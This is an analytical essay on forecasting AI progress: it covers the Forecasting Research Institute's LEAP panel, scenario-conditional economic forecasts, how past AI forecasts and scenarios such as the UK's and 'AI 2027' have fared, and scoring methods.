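### A panel on AI in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) around this combination. The panel began monthly surveys in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. It started with about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give numerical forecasts and written reasons for them. The institute repeats some questions to see who changes their mind, and events have already made some of the forecasts obsolete.

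One question in the first survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots can wash dishes as fast as people |
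| Rapid | AI can compress years of research into months or days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Robots can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. Panelists consider which scenario matches reality *best*, so nearly every outcome falls under exactly one of the three. For example, "slow" would still be the nearest match if progress stopped tomorrow.

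LEAP also uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Panelists divide 100% among the levels according to how likely they think AI is to be at each one in 2040.

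In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average assigned 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, reported that experts had put the chance of level 8 or higher at 63% in summer 2025. By spring 2026, the figure was 70%.

The institute also compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. This share can change a lot when opinions change only a little, because raising one level's probability from 34% to 36% can be enough to make it someone's most likely level. The averages are also imperfect, because they treat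 the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

### What a share of votes means

For the scenario question, the institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute published these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

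*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

| Panelist | Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
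|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50% |
| Ben | 25% | 95% | 35% | 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 35 = 50% |

Asha expects rapid progress but thinks many panelists will fail to recognise it. Ben doubts that progress will be rapid but thinks the panel is easily impressed. Both answer 50%. Nobody could recover their probabilities from these answers without the values in the two middle columns, which the survey did not ask for. The share is certain to equal the probability only if every panelist will recognise rapid progress if it happens and none will see it if it doesn't.

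The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute penalises the squared error, so Asha and Ben should both state the expected share. If it penalised the absolute error, Asha should say 60% and Ben 35%, because those are their median forecasts. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

One of the report's authors, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, explained that the question relies on intersubjective resolution so that the institute can count the panel's votes and reward people who predicted them well. This is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't justify publishing a share of votes as a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the launch announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

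The error matters most for unlikely scenarios. If someone gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects one panelist in ten to misjudge the outcome whether or not it happens, the expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 10%, or about 21%. The institute could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes, though this would still be a forecast of what a panel will say.

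The same critic complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It describes a capable assistant and a robot that can make coffee, but the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Without a slower option, panelists might treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen and adjust their other answers upward. The institute's author replied that "best matching" covers slower futures too, that more scenarios would make the survey harder to answer, and that other questions, such as the Richter scale one, cover the extremes. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

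Events have supported the author's view more on software than on robots. METR's estimate for February 2026, that AI could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time, is close to what the slow scenario requires, though METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. But the reply doesn't answer the worry about anchoring, which the institute could test by giving some panelists a fourth, lower scenario. The low end is also a problem for conditional forecasts, because a forecast for "slow progress" averages over a complete standstill and a world full of useful assistants, which could be very different for an employer.

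### Growth and jobs in each scenario

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios but asked people how probable each was. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy overall and then under each scenario.

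Every group thought rapid progress was the least likely scenario. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% on average, economists 14.0% and the public 18.1%. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and three of their median forecasts. The last row weights each scenario's forecast by its probability.

| | Probability | Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
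|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| Economists' overall forecast | | 2.5% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Weighted average of the scenarios | | 2.5% | 12.6% | 5.6% |

For growth, the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the overall forecast. An economist who gave rapid progress a 50% chance, and reduced the other two scenarios' probabilities in proportion, would forecast 2.8% growth. On these figures, even a large change of mind about AI moves the growth forecast by only 0.3 percentage points.

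In the other two columns, the overall forecasts don't match the scenario forecasts. An overall unemployment forecast of 5.0% would make sense only if slow progress were certain. This doesn't prove that any economist was inconsistent, because the rule applies to the averages of one person's forecasts, and the published figures are medians across many people. A small chance of very heavy AI use, for example, raises the average but hardly affects the median. People also tend to give round numbers, which may explain the 5s and 6s. Still, the same economists' scenario forecasts imply a figure for AI-assisted work about a quarter higher than their overall forecast.

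Some individual forecasts failed a stricter test. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and their growth forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance is 9, so this scenario alone contributes at least 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the overall variance. If their overall forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5, its variance is only 2.25, and the other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, failed this test. Some failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to people's answers. Karger and colleagues also checked for simpler contradictions and let people revise their answers, which they couldn't have done with an overall forecast alone.

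The scenarios made more difference to jobs. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The median economist expected 58.3% in 2050 overall, but 59.2% if AI progress was slow and 55.0% if it was rapid. The gap between slow and rapid is equivalent to more than 10 million people today. A much larger fall was also more likely with rapid progress. The economists' pooled forecasts for that scenario gave a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% by 2050. The scenario itself had a 14% chance, so the combined probability is about 2%, which is small but which a finance ministry could use in planning.

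### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling all the economists' forecasts and dividing the variance into four parts. The table gives the result for GDP growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
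|---|---|---|
| What happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Only the right-hand column shows disagreement, and nearly all of it is about how AI would affect growth. For household income, labour force participation, unemployment and wealth inequality, nearly all the disagreement was also about AI's effects rather than its pace, in both 2030 and 2050. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the pace of AI for 0.2%.

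A rough calculation shows why the bottom row is so small. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and growth in that scenario is about 0.97 points higher than in the others, differences between scenarios contribute a variance of 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97², or 0.11. The total variance is about 2.23, so the scenarios account for 5% of it. This share would be much larger if the economists had expected rapid AI progress to double growth. The finding depends on the surveyed economists' view that even AI that beats people at most tasks would raise growth by only about a point, at least by 2030. The reason they mostly gave was that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

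The division also hides some disagreement about AI. The survey asked for a full range of outcomes only overall and under rapid progress, so the researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, and disagreement about which of those two will happen is counted as disagreement about effects. This probably makes little difference for growth, because the two medians are only 0.6 points apart. A more serious problem is that people who all say "rapid" may have different things in mind. Many participants assumed that AI would be better at mental work than the scenario describes and worse at robotics, whereas an economist who took the scenario's robots literally would expect more job losses. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme views on AI.

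*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on LEAP, found that uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation across its questions. In the economists' survey, uncertainty usually accounted for much more than disagreement did. The difference matters to research funders because experts who disagree may learn something by comparing their reasons, but if each of them is very unsure, even full agreement would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

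### Choosing what to watch

Scoblic and Tetlock wanted each long-range scenario to come with a *question cluster*, a set of precise short-term questions whose answers together suggest whether that future is emerging. Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For the scenario in which China dominates the world, they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They also suggested asking when China's international television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

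Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the 1960s. A sign such as a large troop movement appears only when the troops are on their way, whereas forecasts on a question cluster can change before anything happens. Precise questions also make it harder for analysts who favour one scenario to see signs of it everywhere.

No single forecasting question should change a scenario's probability very much. Suppose an analyst gives the dominant China scenario a 20% chance, and thinks China has a 20% chance of taking Taiwan in that scenario and 7.5% in the others, which makes 10% overall. If China takes Taiwan, the scenario's probability doubles to 40%. But if forecasters only raise the chance of this from 10% to 20%, and the news behind the change bears on nothing else, the scenario's probability rises to only about 22%. Forecasts on a dozen questions that all moved in the same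 direction for different reasons would be much stronger evidence.

Scoblic and Tetlock chose their examples by judgement, and the one about growth was a poor choice. China's economy had not grown by more than 10% in a year since 2010, so the answer was almost certain to be no, which would teach analysts almost nothing. Conditional trees are a way to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

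1. Ask an expert for the probability of the final outcome.
2. Ask for an event by an earlier date, such as 2030, that has at least a 10% chance and would change that probability a lot. Record the new probability.
3. Assume that this event has happened, and ask for another one by a later date, such as 2050. Repeat for 2070.
4. Turn each event into a question that judges can resolve, and ask other forecasters how much each possible answer would change their minds.

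The researchers then rank the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The easiest of several formulas to follow uses the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, so their expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An early warning has a 20% chance of appearing. If it does, they will raise their forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 5%. Their expected score after learning whether it appeared is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.08, so the answer removes about 11% of their uncertainty. Learning whether a more dramatic warning appeared, one that would raise the forecast to 60% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, removes less than 3%.

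McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts worried about AI, and wrote 75 questions, which eight forecasters with strong records rated. The researchers compared 13 of these with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual. Knowing its answer would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

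This is good evidence that popular questions are a bad guide to the distant future, but weaker evidence that the new questions are a good guide. Even the best new question leaves about 94% of the uncertainty in place. The eight raters spent no more than a minute on each forecast and reported how much they expected to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do until 2030 at the earliest. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and fewer questions for most uses.

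People who disagree about AI risk may also need different questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared forecasters who were worried about extinction with sceptics. The worried group would learn most from questions about whether researchers can make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and the sceptics from questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. If a government chose indicators with only one group, their appearance might not change the other group's views.

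METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for indicators that would settle a nearer-term question, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median forecast was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. When the forecasters imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' barely changed, so this result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. Beating people at day-long research tasks would have made little difference, because many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027.

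The forecasters agreed about speed but not about consequences. They also considered extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. With so few people this is only suggestive, but Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among economists. Better tests of AI's abilities might do little to settle arguments about how AI will affect the world.

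### The faults of both parents

Critics can object that a combined forecast has both the arbitrary boundaries of a scenario set and the unsupported numbers of a long-range forecast. An article for the World Economic Forum (2024) makes part of this case, arguing that asking whether North Korea will launch a new missile within a year is very different from asking about the possible future states of a deeply uncertain world. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that good forecasters do little better than chance when predicting three to five years ahead.

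Dividing a hard question into parts doesn't help if every part is a guess. If someone's probability for rapid progress and their forecast of its effects could each be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of four. A single overall guess contains the same two errors, though they are harder to see. But the added detail can make an answer look more reliable than it is, especially when researchers report scenario probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point.

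Readers may also mistake a difference between scenarios for the effect of a policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by eight points, because a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as fiercer competition between countries, and a law that slowed AI might leave those differences in place. Karger and colleagues give the same warning about their estimate of jobs lost to AI. To estimate the law's effect, forecasters would have to answer a separate question about it, as they did for COVID-19 policies.

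Combining the methods corrects some faults. Scenario writers can say how likely they think each scenario is, and forecasters have to consider futures they think improbable. Someone who finds a detailed story too convincing can raise its probability only by lowering that of other scenarios, since the total can't exceed 100%. Researchers can also move the boundary between two classes and see whether the forecast changes. If a forecast for jobs depends heavily on where "moderate" ends and "rapid" begins, a planner should put little weight on it.

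However, combining the methods creates a new scoring problem. Only one of the three scenarios will happen, so nobody can score the conditional forecasts for the other two. By the economists' own numbers, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for rapid progress will go unscored, and those are the ones a government would most want to check before relying on them. The best available substitute is to test the same people on conditional questions about the next year or two. If enough of the conditions come true, a government could at least learn whose conditional forecasts were accurate.

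## How AI forecasts and AI scenarios have fared so far

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked, and some AI scenarios are old enough to compare with events. For both, the useful questions are what people expected, what happened, and whether reading them would have left someone better prepared.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

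| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

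The forecasters did worse on the four AI questions than they did overall. Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so forecasters scored well by giving low probabilities. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

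The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the errors about AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology, and making every forecast bolder would have made the hydrogen and carbon removal forecasts worse.

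An official who relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have been poorly prepared for the AI of 2025. The forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100, so the results don't help decide whose long-range warnings to believe. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

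### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's answers to a survey about the end of 2025, run by the publication AI Digest. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
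|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% (72% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
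| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasts of the benchmark scores were good, apart from a clear miss on cybersecurity and a slight overestimate on software. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey started from an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But even from $6.4 billion, the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would give only about $22 billion, more than $8 billion below the true figure.

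The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to invent new weapons threats, but it could also meet the definition of the higher weapons rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. They didn't expect that either, and they were wrong. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

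People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when AI will transform the economy. The survey's forecasts were roughly right about how good AI would be at mathematics and programming by the end of 2025, but not about how much people would pay for it.

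### Eighteen months of underestimates

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. He found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, expecting progress to be slower than it was. AI experts also expected slower progress, but their errors were smaller. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and things they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

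Todd, a member of the institute's LEAP panel, was more bullish than most of its experts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked on track in October.

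The panel was slow to adjust its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems. The median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a model needed to solve only five to reach that score, which makes the result less dramatic.

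In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert forecast that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR had measured 3.1 hours for the preview of Mythos before the survey closed. The year-end forecasts may prove far too low, even though the forecasters had already seen two years of faster growth.

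Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains at low scores as smaller than they were. On a benchmark where scores rise exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

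The first reason means that the many underestimates are closer to one large error than to dozens of independent ones. If the trend had slowed, forecasts that split the difference would have been too high on nearly every benchmark at once. The underestimates show that forecasters misjudged the acceleration, but they are weak evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress over the next 18 months.

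### A Millennium Prize Problem

One LEAP question shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the details. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and only one had been solved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records forecasts from August and September 2025 of whether AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave about 30% or less, and a quarter gave about 81% or more.

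People with low forecasts argued that such problems need new concepts, and that a problem gifted teenagers can solve in an afternoon is nothing like one that can take a whole career. People with high forecasts often pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems within a year and a half. In September 2026, 20 months after his statement, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though OpenAI rather than Google announced the solution. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was proved with AI.

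Counting the event as having happened gives these Brier scores.

| Forecast for 2040 | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, 30% | (1 − 0.30)² | 0.49 |
| Median, 60% | (1 − 0.60)² | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile, 81% | (1 − 0.81)² | 0.04 |

The median expert's forecasts for nearer dates score much worse, at 0.64 for 2030 and 0.81 for 2027. The panel thought a solution was more likely than not, but expected it much later.

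However, these scores assume that the question resolved when the proof appeared. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which cannot happen until two years after publication. A proof from November 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027, and the median forecast of 10% for that date will get an excellent score of 0.01 instead of 0.81. The 2030 question could still resolve either way. For the one prize already awarded, the institute's decision came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would change the 2030 score from 0.64 to 0.04.

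Mayland had read the rules and gave only 2% for 2027, but he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians. This was skilful forecasting, but a reader who saw only the 2% could have concluded that he thought AI was far from solving such a problem.

Even on the simpler reading, one question is weak evidence of who forecasts well. A forecaster who said 81% gave the outcome 2.7 times the probability that one who said 30% did. Someone who started with no preference between the two should now be about 73% confident in the first. The forecasts for 2027 distinguish forecasters better, because they ranged from 3% at the lower quartile to 20% at the upper, a ratio of nearly seven. The date surprised almost everyone. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, and he himself had given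 a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### How the UK rewrote its scenarios

The UK government's AI scenarios have no probabilities to score, but its revision of them shows which parts had become outdated. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the five scenarios that officials developed in 2023 and warns that the pace of AI development might soon make some of them outdated. The June 2026 edition explains what happened to each.

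| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | What the office changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Renamed it because AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively: even if progress slows, companies will find new uses for existing systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Renamed it, cut capability from 3 to 1 so that it represents a slowdown, and described more of the benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Renamed it and raised adoption from 3 to 5, because widespread job losses would require many firms to use AI |
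| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Renamed it and cut safety from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Merged it with the scenario above because the two overlapped |
| None | Augmented Growth | Added a future in which AI is highly capable and safer but has not replaced most workers |

The clearest error was in AI Disappoints, the slowest scenario in the 2023 set, which underestimated progress. In it, AI improved only "somewhat" between the early 2020s and 2030. By June 2026, more than three years before that date, the Government Office for Science was describing systems that already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields.

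The scores are a poor guide to how far expectations moved, because the scale covers only what seems plausible for 2030 at the time of writing. The Wild West's 2023 capability score of 3 and its successor's score of 1 are therefore on different scales. The office may also have wanted a second slow future for balance.

Some revisions corrected the reasoning instead of responding to events. One 2023 scenario had AI disrupting the workforce with only middling adoption, which was hard to believe even then. The office had also deliberately left out largely favourable futures so that every scenario would challenge policy. This made the set less useful to a department that wanted to test its plans against a future in which AI brought rapid growth and most people kept their jobs. The revised set adds such a future, called Augmented Growth.

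The old set still had strengths. Two of its five futures had the highest capability score, and four had weak international cooperation. It also included a world with many developers, some of them in authoritarian states. China has since become the leader in models that anyone can download, and American policy has moved away from safety towards growth. An official who tested plans against all five futures would have been better prepared for this than one who relied on the superforecasters' low probabilities. But the scenarios described 2030, so they did not show how much would change by 2026.

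### Grading "AI 2027"

A single storyline with dates is easier to check. The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025, with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. The scenario describes in short steps how AI takes over AI research and becomes able to take control from humanity, with figures for revenue, computing power and the speed of research along the way.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors have graded AI 2027 by comparing its pace with that of actual events. If a quantity takes 16 months to reach the level it reached after 12 in the scenario, events are moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after about 27 months. They calculated on this basis that an Automated Coder would arrive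 in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo used the result to check the dates from his model.

They also graded the story's events, and thought the part on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up very well. Chinese models were about as far behind American ones as in the story. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but this had not happened. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the story's leading company. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which was not rising at all on the survey measure they had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

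AI company revenue grew faster than in the story. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

An average pace of 70% to 90% is impressive for a story that many readers thought extreme, but its authors graded it themselves and had to make several judgement calls. They removed predictions about 2025 from the latest comparison. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began, which makes progress since then look slower relative to the story. People also remember a storyline partly because it came close, so judging storylines as a method would require collecting all the ones published in 2025, including those that nobody now mentions.

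Todd points out that the story followed the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later than the story's. The slower pace of events therefore does not show that they expected too much. A reader who treated the story as a fast but plausible case, and allowed for some delay, would have been well prepared for AI that writes most of a company's code, but would have expected the Chinese government to do more than it has.

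### LEAP's scenarios in late 2026

The panel's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe the end of 2030, so nobody can yet say which will fit best. But AI in late 2026 already matches different scenarios in different fields.

AI progress in mathematics resembles the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into months or days. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, besides the two Millennium Prize Problems. The slow scenario requires only that AI review the literature as well as a capable PhD student. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The moderate scenario requires a faster route to better solar cells, which depends on experiments as well as reasoning.

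In software, AI is somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios. By February it was close to meeting the slow scenario's standard of completing half of all one-day freelance jobs. The moderate scenario requires it to complete almost all five-day jobs, which means about 40 hours of work per job at a success rate well above 80%. AI was still well short of that, since the length of task it could complete 80% of the time was heading for about six hours at the end of the year.

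Robotics is the least advanced area. Even in the slow scenario, robots unload dishwashers in some homes, but robotics has no widely used equivalent of METR's time horizon to measure how close they are to doing so. The panel seems to have expected this unevenness. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted in 2025 that half the panel would still consider the physical world a serious limitation for AI in 2030, and that 30% would say the same of reasoning.

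If the panel voted today, a panelist who cared most about research could reasonably choose "rapid", and one who cared most about housework could choose "slow". The three scenarios were based on the assumption that abilities would advance roughly together. That assumption has held up worse than any single line in the descriptions, and changing the scenarios' probabilities would not fix it. The OECD's variants, in which some abilities lag behind others, are closer to what has happened.

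### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Most forecasters expected AI to become capable more slowly than it did, though the 2025 survey was a partial exception. The UK officials also assumed too little progress in their slowest scenario. So did the OECD team in its stall scenario, and AI passed the ceiling they had assumed in less than three months. "AI 2027" described somewhat faster progress than has occurred.

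Forecasters underestimated adoption, as did the one storyline that gave figures. Most of the forecasts Todd scored had AI assisting with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be a rare overestimate. The UK's scenarios are harder to judge on adoption because the office changed those scores mainly to make each story coherent.

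Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive at the pace that optimists about timelines predict, but useful only at the pace that sceptics predict. Epoch's own results fit the first half of the remark better than the second, because revenue grew faster than even people with short timelines expected, presumably because customers found AI useful.

Forecasts about the wider economy look much better, because most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They could be right about this and still badly wrong about revenue. The $30.4 billion that the three companies were earning at the end of 2025 is about 0.1% of American GDP, so even an error of half that amount would be too small to notice in the national accounts. The UK and LEAP scenarios mostly describe effects in 2030, so there has been little chance to test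 them on this.

Both the 2025 forecasters and "AI 2027" predicted more public worry about AI than their chosen surveys showed. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how soon other people will start thinking about it too.

Forecasters deserve less credit for their good record on GDP and jobs than it might seem, because anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have predicted no large effect yet. That assumption did well in the 2022 tournament because so many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, but it would have failed on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. Forecasters have not yet had to predict when AI's effect on employment will become large, which is the forecast a labour ministry would need.

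## Climate science and central banking, which have tried both

AI forecasts have only a few years of results, but climate scientists and central bankers have been publishing forecasts for governments since the 1990s, both with and without probabilities. Climate scientists wrote emissions scenarios without likelihoods, and economists later added probabilities for one particular use. The Bank of England published probabilities for nearly three decades, until an outside reviewer advised it to use scenarios instead.

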